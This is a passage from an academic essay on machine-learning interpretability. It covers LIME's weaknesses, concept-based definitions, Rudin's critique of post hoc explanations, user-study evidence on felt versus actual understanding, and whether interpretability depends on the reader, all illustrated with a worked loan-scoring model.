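Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, proved that if a model is linear and LIME uses enough samples, LIME's numbers are proportional to the model's true weights, and LIME ignores inputs the model does not use. But people mostly need LIME for models that are not linear, and it can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the inputs into regions and give one output for each. Garreau and von Luxburg's earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), found that poor settings can also make LIME miss important features.

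LIME also chooses its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues called the method "fairly robust" to this noise, but later results are mixed. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) found LIME very consistent when explaining a system that detects faults, but more variable for a neural network that estimated energy use, at least for buildings near the boundary between two types. An applicant who asked twice and received two different main reasons would be right to distrust both. Researchers have proposed several variants with better sampling, and *ABLE* (2025) lists some of them.

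Comparisons with newer methods often go against LIME, though they usually come from the people who invented the newer method. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025), for example, reports larger and more variable errors for LIME than for its own alternative. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME matched the original model better on average across the whole neighbourhood, but did worse on 15 of 16 benchmarks when only cases sharing the features named in the explanation were counted. If an explanation names a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments, the reader will naturally apply it to other people with the same record, and it may be wrong about them.

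*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that an explanation that faithfully reproduces a model may also reproduce its errors, such as the asthma pattern in the pneumonia research.

### A definition that includes the reader

LIME's formula limits the length of an explanation but does not represent what the reader means by the words in it. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, by Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, tries to include this. It defines interpretability for a stated reader, h, who could be an expert, a group of people or even another AI system. The reader has a vocabulary of concepts, a way of judging how far each concept applies to a case, and limited time or computing power. A model is interpretable for this reader if it meets three premises:

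- **Shared meaning.** The model and the reader agree on what each concept means. If the reader considers an object round, so must the model.
- **Output fixed by the concepts.** Changing anything outside the shared concepts leaves the output the same. If a model calls an object an apple because it is small and round, changing the background of the picture must make no difference.
- **Manageable combinations.** The model combines the concepts only in ways the reader can work through.

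The authors express the first premise as a formula:

c(g·z) = ρ(c(z)), where ρ(s) > s

Here z is a case and c(z) is the model's score for how far a concept, such as "large", applies to it. The symbol g stands for any change that makes the concept apply more in the reader's judgement, and g·z is the case after that change. The function ρ turns the old score into a higher one. For example, if enlarging an apple makes it "larger" to the reader, the model's score for "large" must go up. The formula doesn't specify the size of the increase, because people can measure the same thing in different units.

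This makes the order of cases more important than their exact scores. In a small simulation, the network that came closest to the target scores on average also put two cases in the wrong order most often. The next test used three existing models that handle both images and text, and copies of a picture that became steadily redder. The models often got the order wrong, and for two of them, swapping the positions of the two pictures could change the answer.

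The internal representations of one of these models, Moondream2, contained the information needed to order the pictures by redness. The researchers recovered the order perfectly by comparing these representations with those of examples already sorted by redness. They think the fault probably arose when the model translated this information into an answer.

The third premise depends on what the reader can handle. A reader who can only follow straight-line relationships needs the output for a middle case to equal the average of the outputs on either side. With one, two and three missed payments, the refused applicant's score would be 0.2, −0.6 and −1.4, and the middle score is exactly the average of the other two. The chances of repayment would be about 55%, 35% and 20%. The average of the first and last is about 37% rather than 35%, so this reader can handle the score but not quite the chance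 of repayment.

### Two readers of the loan model

Suppose an experienced loan officer and a new colleague both use the lender's loan model. The colleague came from an insurance company, where a higher "score" meant a riskier customer. When an applicant's missed payments go from one to two, the model's score falls from 0.2 to −0.6. The loan officer agrees that the score should fall, but the newcomer expects it to rise, so the first premise holds for only one of them. The lender can fix this by calling the number a "repayment score", without retraining the model.

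Suppose the lender has added a fourth input without telling the readers, and it subtracts 1 from the score in certain postcodes. Two applicants each have an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and one missed payment. One scores 0.2 and gets the loan. The other lives in one of those postcodes, scores −0.8 and is refused. The applicants are the same on every concept the two readers know about, but the outputs differ, so the second premise fails for both readers. A new label would not fix this, so the lender must either remove the input or tell the readers about it. Telling them would satisfy the premise, because both know what a postcode is, but it would not make the practice fair.

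Finally, suppose the lender replaces the formula with a rule that grants a loan only if an applicant meets a thousand conditions, each in plain words that both readers understand the same way. The first two premises can hold, but the third fails because nobody can keep the whole rule in mind. As with the ten-level decision tree, a single refusal may still be easy to explain.

This is a clear improvement on "understandable to a human", because it separates three problems that need different remedies. But whoever applies it must do a good deal of work to find out what the readers mean by "score" and how much they can follow. If they guess wrong, the model won't be interpretable to its actual readers. The paper says it remains unclear whether its three premises cover everything that interpretability requires.

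### Whether accuracy has to suffer

The most ambitious claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". The authors accept that the premises have a cost if a model relies on concepts alone. They write this as:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Z is the full input, C is the set of concepts, Y is the true answer, and Ŷ is the output of the best model the reader can understand. I measures how much information one variable gives about another. Because the concepts come from the input, they cannot contain more information about the answer than the input does, and they often contain less. Limiting how the model combines the concepts can lose more information.

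They add a second part, called a residual, which uses the whole input to supply what the concepts miss. The residual must not affect how the concept-based part trains, so that switching it off leaves the model that the concepts alone would have produced. Ideally, changing a concept also moves the output by the same amount whether the residual is on or off. In the loan model, the three-feature formula could be the concept-based part and the postcode effect could be the residual. One fewer missed payment would then add 0.8 to the score in every postcode.

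This was tested on small language models trained on simple stories with 623 concepts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. A model restricted to concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one. Adding a residual closed most of the gap, and the paper's proposed design did best among the interpretable models. It also kept much of the concepts' influence. Switching on a group of related concepts more than doubled the probability of the words that go with them.

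These results are good, but they fall short of the abstract's statement that such models "match the performance" of ordinary ones. The models are also tiny, and the comparison is not quite equal because the ordinary model has about 4.2 million parameters and the proposed one has about 6 million.

A more basic difficulty is that the paper counts its design as meeting the second premise, when this is clearly true only of the concept-based part. With the residual on, two inputs with identical concepts can get different outputs, just as two applicants did because of the hidden postcode. With the residual off, the language model performs about as poorly as the one restricted to concepts. Much of the model's fluency therefore comes from the residual, which the reader cannot follow.

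Steerling-8B, a language model that Guide Labs built around concepts, is a larger test. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that capability and interpretability both improved with more training compute. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model beats LLaMA2-7B and Deepseek-7B on average, but both date from 2023. Barbiero and colleagues found that Steerling-8B's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of its roughly 33,000 human-labelled concepts. They concede that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect directly, and cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse, so the third premise is still a real constraint.

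In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, especially for tables of meaningful features such as age or income. The claim is more convincing for data like this, which already comes in readers' terms. When Rudin's team predicted failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved accuracy more than the choice of method did. How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model seems to depend on how much of the useful information readers have concepts for. They may have concepts for nearly all of it in a loan application, but for much less in a photograph or a page of prose.

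### Rudin's objection and the idealisation reply

A model that already works in its readers' terms needs no translation. Rudin recommends such models for high-stakes decisions and argues that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". A completely faithful explanation would be equivalent to the original model and could replace it, so any other explanation is wrong in some cases. If an explanation disagrees with the model in 10% of cases and readers cannot tell which ones, they cannot rely on it in any case.

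Rudin adds that an explanation can match a model's outputs without describing how the model produces them. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict new arrests. Journalists at ProPublica built a simpler model that used race, among other inputs, to predict COMPAS's outputs, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could predict the outputs well even if COMPAS never used race directly. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations.

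An explanation can also omit so much that it tells the reader very little. Saliency maps, for example, highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. Rudin shows maps for one photograph of a dog in which the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Leblanc reproduces a more worrying example, in which a network trained on correct labels and one trained on random labels gave similar maps.

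The first part of Rudin's argument is strong against a second model that stands in for the first, which is what Rudin means by an explanation. It is weaker against partial statements. "One fewer missed payment would have been enough" is entirely true of the refused applicant and is not meant to reproduce the whole model. An explanation that is wrong for some cases may also be safe to use if people know which ones. The points system fails for some applicants with many missed payments, and a lender could say so. The COMPAS problem is harder to avoid, because it would remain even if the two models' outputs agreed perfectly.

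Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, offers a more general defence. Fleisher restates the objection as three premises:

1. The explanation does not compute the same function as the original model.
2. It sometimes disagrees with the original model's outputs.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models they know are false. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature as if its molecules did not interact. They do, and a more complicated equation accounts for this. But the simple law is accurate enough in many conditions, and a student who learns it understands something real about gases.

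Fleisher calls deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealisations and argues that LIME's are similar. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They focus on small changes, which an applicant is most likely to be able to make. They also show which factors do not matter by setting their effects to zero. When the gas law sets the interaction between molecules to zero, a competent user sees that this cannot be literally true and concludes that the effect is too small to matter.

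This counters the claim that post hoc explanations can never provide understanding, but it does not show that current ones usually do, and Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare. Different methods often give conflicting results about which features mattered, and some can be deliberately manipulated. Physicists also know fairly well when the gas law stops working, while a user of LIME may have no idea where its explanation stops being accurate.

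Whether a simplification needs flagging also depends on the reader. A data scientist who sees no bar for postcode in a LIME chart knows that the method shows only the largest effects near one case. A refused applicant without a machine learning background may reasonably conclude from the same chart that the lender ignores postcodes, which could be false.

Some idealisations are harmful even when experts make them. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) describes a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers later had to remove the simplification. It was unacceptable because it distorted the comparison people wanted to make, not simply because it was false, since the gas law is false too. Similarly,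 leaving a small postcode effect out of an explanation may do little harm to an applicant who wants to know which debts to pay off, but it would hide the effect from an official looking for discrimination.

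## How to tell whether a reader has understood

A loan applicant who says a LIME chart makes sense may have understood the lender's model, or may only have found the chart easy to read. A definition of interpretability based on human understanding needs a test that can distinguish the two. Researchers have proposed several such tests, and a reader can pass one and fail another.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

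A test also has to specify what the reader should understand. Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency:

- Simulatability concerns the whole model, which a person must be able to work through in reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one question in a decision tree picks out patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
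- Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Linear models have it, because their training provably reaches a single solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep learning came with no such guarantee.

The loan model does well on all three. People, Lipton notes, have none of them.

Simulatability depends on a model's size as well as its type. If the lender expanded its formula to 10,000 features, working out one score by hand would take about 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions, which is more than two days without a break at ten seconds per operation. The small network from Google's course has four hidden neurons. If they replace negative results with zero, working out its output takes 16 multiplications, 16 additions and four comparisons, or about six minutes at the same pace. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, lists of rules or decision trees are interpretable in themselves.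 Someone could also do the network's arithmetic without knowing what the four neurons stood for, in which case the network would be simulatable for that person but not decomposable.

### Tests with and without people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels, according to whether real people take part and whether the task is real.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. For example, loan officers could decide on actual applications with and without an explanation of the model's output, while researchers count how many of the model's errors the officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to compare the model's explanations with ones that people write for each other. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it takes a lot of experts' time.

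Human-grounded evaluation gives real people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's decisions about fictional loan applicants. It is cheaper and allows larger samples, but the participants are often lay people standing in for loan officers.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers measure a formal property, such as the number of features in an explanation, without testing people. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this makes most sense once experiments with people have shown that the property matters.

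Researchers often skip those experiments. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most machine learning work relies on evaluation without people. Counterfactual explanations describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding that only 7% of the papers proposing methods for producing them included any evaluation with users.

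Some researchers now use a second model in place of the reader. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains a model with the same architecture as the original to predict the original's outputs with the help of explanations, and treats that model's success as an estimate of how useful the explanations are to people. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses language models as predictors, but tests some of the explanations on people to check whether the results agree. The second approach is safer, because a model with the original's architecture may be able to use an explanation that a human reader would find meaningless.

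### Two prediction tests

For simplified tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest two tests based on prediction. In forward simulation, the reader gets an explanation and an input and has to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is right. Take an applicant with an income of 30, a debt ratio of 0.2 and one missed payment:

z = 1 + 0.05 × 30 − 4 × 0.2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.9

The score is above zero, so the lender grants the loan. The estimated chance of repayment is about 71%. A reader who had learned only that the model lowers the score for low incomes and missed payments might well predict a refusal.

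In counterfactual simulation, the reader gets an explanation, an input and the output, and has to say what would change the output to a desired one. The applicant with an income of 40, a debt ratio of 0.5 and two missed payments scored −0.6, and so needs at least 0.6 more. Any one of these changes would be enough:

- one missed payment fewer, which adds 0.8
- a debt ratio of 0.35 or less, since 4 × 0.15 = 0.6
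- an income of 52 or more, since 0.05 × 12 = 0.6

Researchers now often use the term for a slightly different task. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), counterfactual simulation means predicting the output for an altered input after seeing the original case. For example, a reader might be asked whether the same applicant would get the loan with one missed payment and an income of 35. The answer is no, but only just, because the score would be −0.05. A reader who remembers that one fewer missed payment was enough, but forgets that this assumed an income of 40, would wrongly answer yes.

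A score on either test means little without a baseline. The model grants loans to 17 of the 27 imaginary applicants used earlier, so someone who always answers "granted" gets 17 right. Someone who applies the one-line rule about two missed payments gets 20. Domain knowledge can also inflate the score. An experienced loan officer may predict most decisions without seeing an explanation, because the officer and the model usually agree. The most informative cases are those where the model's decision differs from the one the officer would make.

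### Comparing a reader's errors

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *TIP*, make the comparison with a baseline part of the definition of interpretability. A procedure for conveying information to a reader is δ-interpretable if:

error with the information ≤ δ × error without it

The smallest δ that satisfies this is the reader's error with the explanation divided by their error without it. A value near 0 means a large improvement, 1 means no change, and anything above 1 means the reader got worse. If a loan officer misjudges 20 of 100 applicants alone and 15 with an explanation, δ is 15/20, or 0.75.

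*A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures* (2017), a workshop paper by the same team, reports a real case. The researchers trained a list of at most four rules on data from a semiconductor factory and showed it to an engineer, who found and fixed a problem with some gas flows. The share of wafers within specification rose from 80% to 81%, so the error fell from 20% to 19%, and δ, the new error divided by the old, is 0.95. A simple model can also take the place of the human reader. Adding 19 diagnosis categories to a linear model of medical costs reduced its average error from 103.64% to 95.83% of the mean cost, so δ is about 0.925.

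These are errors on the reader's own task, not in predicting the model's outputs. Measuring them suits a lender that wants better decisions, but it is an imperfect test of understanding. The loan officer could make fewer errors by copying the model's outputs without understanding them. An officer who already judged applicants perfectly would have no errors to reduce, however well they came to understand the model. A doctor who correctly understood that the pneumonia model predicts a lower risk of death for patients with asthma might make worse decisions. Dhurandhar and colleagues accept this last possibility. They compare the explainer to a teacher, who was interpretable but bad if the student's performance gets worse.

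The same ratio can measure understanding more directly if the error is the reader's error in forward simulation. A reader who mispredicts 10 of the 27 decisions without an explanation and 7 with the one-line rule has a ratio of 0.7.

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, compare the reader's outputs with the model's. In their definition, one system understands another on a given input if the two outputs differ by less than a set tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the model puts the refused applicant's chance of repayment at 35%, a reader who estimates 33% understands the model on that input. The degree of understanding is the share of inputs on which the outputs are this close.

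Their stricter definition applies when the intermediate steps are also visible, and it requires every step in the model to match a step in the reader's own reasoning. For the refused applicant, the reader would have to add 2 for income, subtract 2 for the debt ratio and subtract 1.6 for missed payments. The reader may also take steps that the model lacks, so understanding in this sense doesn't have to be mutual.

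Pan and Zhang concede that nobody can apply this fully to people, who may recognise a handwritten 4 from its strokes or at a glance. They instead ask users whether individual parts of a network correspond to something meaningful. This is practical, but it again relies on the user's opinion.

### When seeing the model makes its mistakes harder to notice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiments on these questions. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two features or eight and whether people could see its weights. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and the model's predictions were nearly always the same across conditions,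 so differences in behaviour came mostly from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments. Those with a model then guessed its prediction for each of twelve more, saw the actual prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. As expected, people were best at predicting the two-feature model with visible weights. They were worst at predicting the eight-feature model with visible weights, so showing all eight weights was less helpful than showing none. Although people could predict the simple model better, they did not follow it more closely than the hidden eight-feature one, even on ordinary apartments, where accepting its predictions would have improved their estimates.

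The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of how odd this combination was, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels. It disappeared in the third, in which 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

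Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the apartment. People who accurately guessed the model's high price may also have anchored on their guess. The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and the effect still appeared, so anchoring on the guess cannot fully explain it. When a message warned people about the unusual combination of rooms, the difference between visible and hidden models nearly disappeared.

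This is good evidence against assuming that a visible model helps people catch errors, but it comes from lay people using one kind of model in one housing market. The researchers designed the odd apartments by looking at the weights and seeing that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms. So the weights that seem to have distracted the participants were useful to people who knew what to look for and had time to look for it.

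In a more recent study, Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI model. One group got no explanation, one got scores for the importance of each feature, and two got counterfactual explanations. One of these two groups was given a single alternative value, and the other a range. For the loan model, the first kind of explanation would give "a debt ratio of 0.35" and the second "any debt ratio from 0 to 0.35".

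People who saw ranges estimated the true prices better than those with no explanation. They also let the AI decide more often, at least when they had all the facts about the house. But when people saw only a house's details and had to guess the AI's prediction, no group did significantly better than another. Röber and colleagues describe ranges as clearly superior, though the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant.

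In the apartment experiments, showing people a simple model improved their predictions of its output but not their decisions. Röber and colleagues found that an explanation improved people's decisions but not their predictions of the model. Their price estimates may have improved simply because they stayed closer to the AI's, which tended to be more accurate. Whether explanations "work" therefore depends on which outcome one measures. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that a 2024 survey found inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance across user studies, and attributed them mainly to differences in method.

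### Felt and actual understanding

People are poor judges of their own understanding, which is a problem for the many studies that simply ask readers whether they have understood. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the original experiments, which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil published in 2002. People rated how well they understood everyday things such as zips and can openers, then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of them worked. Afterwards they rated their understanding lower. Psychologists call this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth, and it was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

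Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, argues that understanding is an ability, while the sense of understanding is a feeling that only roughly indicates it. People use this feeling to judge when they know enough to stop looking, so a reader who gets it from a tidy chart before they understand will stop asking questions too early.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested this with a model that predicted loan defaults. They ran a moderated study with 40 people and an online study with 107. Most participants had little practical knowledge of AI. They explored a table of loan requests, coloured to show how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted risk. They then wrote down how they thought the model worked and answered eight prediction questions.

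The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 before seeing any explanations and 4.75 afterwards. They answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing, and the moderated group averaged 2.85. Answering the questions barely changed the online group's ratings, but their average rating fell to 3.64 once they saw their results. The explanations probably taught them something, but less than they thought.

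Baer and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. They showed 200 people curves with a coloured stretch that supposedly marked what an AI had used to put each curve in class A or class B. A peak in the relevant stretch meant A and a dip meant B. The researchers used no real AI, so they could control exactly how faithful the colouring was. The curves were abstract, so nobody could rely on domain knowledge. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without it.

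| Overlap between the colouring and the stretch that decided the class | Average share of decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness mattered, but even with perfectly faithful explanations, many people scored near the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who reported only faithfulness, or who relied on people's ratings of their own understanding, would have missed this. In the group with the least faithful explanations, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group had barely beaten guessing. Ratings and accuracy were related only when the explanations were fully faithful, and even then not strongly.

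Readers can apparently tell fairly well whether they have followed what an explanation says, but they are worse at noticing what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), the explanations that people found easy were also the ones whose stated content they understood best. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, point out that lay people often read a counterfactual explanation as if it ranked the features by importance. An applicant who hears that one fewer missed payment would have been enough may conclude that missed payments did the most damage, when in fact they took off 1.6 points and the debt ratio took off 2.

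### A reader who has memorised the answers

Successful prediction, like a feeling of understanding, may not show that a reader has understood. Suppose a reader has memorized a table of the loan model's decisions for every combination of whole-number income from 0 to 200, debt ratio from 0 to 1 in hundredths, and number of missed payments from 0 to 20, which makes 426,321 entries. The reader has never seen the formula but passes every forward test on these applicants. They can also pass the counterfactual test by searching the table for a similar applicant who got the loan.

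This reader passes the test of Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, as does the broker who predicts the lender's decisions without knowing the reasons. The reader also passes under Pan and Zhang's first definition, but fails under their stricter one because remembering an entry involves no step that matches adding 2 for income.

A change to the model shows what the memoriser lacks. If the lender halves the weight on missed payments to 0.4, anyone who knows the formula can work out that the refused applicant now scores 0.2 and gets the loan, but the memoriser has to learn a new table. Ylikoski treats prediction as only one sign of understanding, alongside the ability to control, repair or explain a thing. But Ylikoski also holds that what goes on in someone's head does not matter as long as they perform correctly. On this view, the memoriser's case shows only that prediction is too narrow a test, since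 the memoriser would fail other questions. This seems right, and it avoids having to look inside the reader's mind.

Real readers can also predict well without being able to state the rule. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 23 of the people who saw fully faithful explanations predicted at least 80% of the decisions, but only 12 of those 23 could name the rule. Of the other 11, nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to link a shape with an answer without realising that this was the rule, and others may have known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Conversely, in the group with 85% overlap, nine of the 17 people who named the right pattern predicted fewer than 80% of the decisions. Researchers will therefore learn more by testing both abilities than by only adding prediction questions.

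Whether memorising a model's outputs is enough depends on the reader's task. An applicant deciding whether to reapply needs only the few table entries closest to their own case. An official looking for discrimination also needs to know the reasons for the model's decisions. If the model also subtracted a point in certain postcodes, someone who had memorised a table expanded to include postcodes could predict every resulting refusal without noticing that postcode was the reason.

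## Does interpretability belong to the model or depend on the reader?

People often call a model interpretable in the way they might call it large or fast, as if the word described the model alone. A short argument from the common definition suggests otherwise:

1. A model is interpretable if someone can explain it in terms a human understands.
2. Whether a person understands given terms depends on what that person knows.
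3. People differ in what they know.
4. So no model is interpretable without further qualification. It can only be interpretable to someone.

Nobody seriously disputes the third premise, but the conclusion follows only if "a human" in the first premise means the particular person who needs the explanation. If it means "at least one human", a model counts as interpretable once a single engineer understands it, regardless of who needs the explanation. If it means "every human", even the loan model fails, because a five-year-old cannot follow it. The "at least one human" reading is coherent, but knowing that the lender's statistician understands the formula is of little use to the refused applicant. Murdoch and colleagues and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by including a particular audience in their definitions.

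### Where an explanation can stop

In 1983, a BBC interviewer asked the physicist Richard Feynman why magnets repel each other when the same poles come close together. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2020) recount his reply, which illustrates the second premise, in *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence*. Feynman argued that a proper explanation would have to take account of what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could lead to new questions. A physicist might be content with an answer about the electrons in the magnets, but someone who has never heard of electrons would have to ask about those next. Where the explanation can stop therefore depends on the listener, even though the magnets are the same.

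*What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) gives the example of a doctor who adjusts the explanation of a diagnosis to the listener. The doctor tells a patient the main things the tests revealed, without saying how the tests work, but can give colleagues a technical account of how the symptoms and results lead to the same diagnosis.

These examples show that whether an explanation is good depends on the listener. It doesn't follow that interpretability does too, and Atakishiyev and colleagues call it a "static property of the model". They want to give every model an interpretability score, with small decision trees near the top and deep neural networks near the bottom. Yet they also define an interpretable model as one that "a human user can read or inspect" and analyse part by part. A score based on this definition would depend on which user they had in mind.

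### Knowledge and purpose

Several philosophers accept that interpretability depends on the reader. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, starts from a definition of opacity that Paul Humphreys proposed in 2009 for computer simulations. A system is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". Zednik takes these to be the steps or states that the person could cite to explain an output. It follows that no system is opaque in itself, and that a system can stop being opaque to someone who learns more. The relevant elements also vary from person to person. An engineer may need to know a network's weights, while other people need an explanation that mentions objects, colours or intentions.

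This definition is hard to apply because, as *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out, it is never clear in advance which knowledge will be relevant. Before anyone noticed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data, few people would have listed the hospitals' intensive care policy among the things they needed to know about the model.

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that explanations have no clear goal until someone has defined what it means for a person to understand a model. Páez holds that some fairly simple models are opaque only to users who lack the right background, and that even decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable. These differences between users are likely to last. A physics student is supposed to become an expert eventually, but nobody expects a doctor or parole officer who uses a model to become a computer scientist.

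In *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, Zhou and Danks (2020) use "intelligibility" as an umbrella term for interpretability and related ideas. They hold that it depends on a person's goals as well as their knowledge, so two people with the same knowledge may need different things from a model. Someone may want to know which changes to the input would change the output, what the system is for and when it works, or how its internal processes produce the result. A deep network can be intelligible in the first of these ways, because people can alter the inputs and see what happens. But Zhou and Danks think such networks are almost never intelligible in the last way, at least with the methods available in 2020.

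Intelligible models are a subset of all models, so the best intelligible model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall. Zhou and Danks object that this familiar argument treats accuracy as the only goal anyone could have. Their view also implies that the subset differs from person to person. A lender might lose almost no accuracy by switching to a model its statisticians can follow, but a good deal more if every applicant had to follow it too.

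In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. A model is explainable to an audience to the extent that an explainer can give that audience the information it needs to draw the inferences the purpose requires. They compare this to understanding a fridge. Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but not well enough to repair it, as Jill does.

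The people discussing whether a model is explainable set the purpose, which may differ from what the audience wants. For example, an applicant may only want the money, while a regulator thinks applicants should be able to challenge a refusal. The regulator can truthfully say that the model is not explainable to applicants for that purpose, even if no applicant has complained. Nyrup and Robinson consider this an advantage because it exposes disagreements about what people ought to be able to do.

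They also list five obstacles to explaining a model, which helps to separate the model's contribution from the reader's:

- The explainer may keep the relevant information secret.
- The audience may not know the technical vocabulary.
- The model may be too complex to reason about.
- The audience may be unable to connect the model's terms with any of its own concepts.
- The audience may lack the domain knowledge to see why a connection matters.

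Only complexity is a feature of the model itself. To illustrate the last two obstacles, Nyrup and Robinson imagine a system that predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using the rule that activity in a certain group of pixels makes a jam more likely. The rule is equally simple whichever pixels it uses. If the pixels are scattered across several cameras, the rule means nothing to anyone. If they show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, it makes sense. If they show a car park in another part of the city, people can tell what they are looking at but not why it matters.

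Nyrup and Robinson also examine a model that researchers in China built to predict whether patients with brain injuries would recover consciousness. The researchers wrote that it had "good interpretability". The model is a linear function of nine features, including measures of activity in particular brain areas. Nyrup and Robinson find it plausible that the model is highly explainable to neuroscientists who want to build on the research. That doesn't make it explainable to a patient's family, who are unlikely to know what a connection between two brain networks has to do with recovering consciousness.

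### Whether anything can count as an explanation

If the standard depends on the audience and the purpose, a bad explanation might pass because it suits somebody. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a coma patient's relatives, who believe in astrology, asking why a system predicts that the patient will not wake. If the only purpose were to help the relatives tell a coherent story about the illness, an astrological explanation could count as a good one. Nyrup and Robinson accept this, but reply that people nearly always want a story that is also true or accurate, and that giving the relatives only a coherent one would be paternalistic and possibly manipulative.

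Zhou and Danks similarly accept that false statements can sometimes make a system more intelligible. A simplified description does no harm if it is wrong only about conditions the user never encounters. They still recommend giving true information by default.

I find these replies mostly convincing. The lender's chatbot gave length of residence as the reason for a refusal. However clear that answer seemed, it would not help an applicant who wanted to know what to change. Zhou and Danks ask whether a person has the understanding that their goals require, and explicitly set aside whether the system merely appears intelligible to them. By that standard, interpretability depends on the reader, but an applicant can still be wrong in thinking that a model is interpretable to them.

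### Explanation without understanding

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, dispute the first premise. They think that people who discuss neural networks confuse explaining something with making it understandable. For example, we can explain why a steel ball bearing moves across a table by saying that someone has brought a magnet near it and magnets attract steel. A physicist could give a longer explanation that includes the distance, the friction and more detailed laws. The longer version is harder to follow, but it is no less an explanation of the movement. On this view, an explanation of magnets exists even if Feynman's interviewer doesn't understand it.

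Erasmus and colleagues apply this to an 18-layer network that classifies the density of breast tissue in mammograms. To explain one result, someone could list every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network outputs the most probable category. The result follows from this list by deduction, as it would from the longer list for a larger network. They conclude that complexity does not make a network less explainable, only harder to understand.

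For them, interpretation is something a person does to an explanation in order to produce a more understandable one. The loan formula offers a simple example. Multiplying it by 20 gives:

20z = 20 + income − 80 × debt ratio − 16 × missed payments

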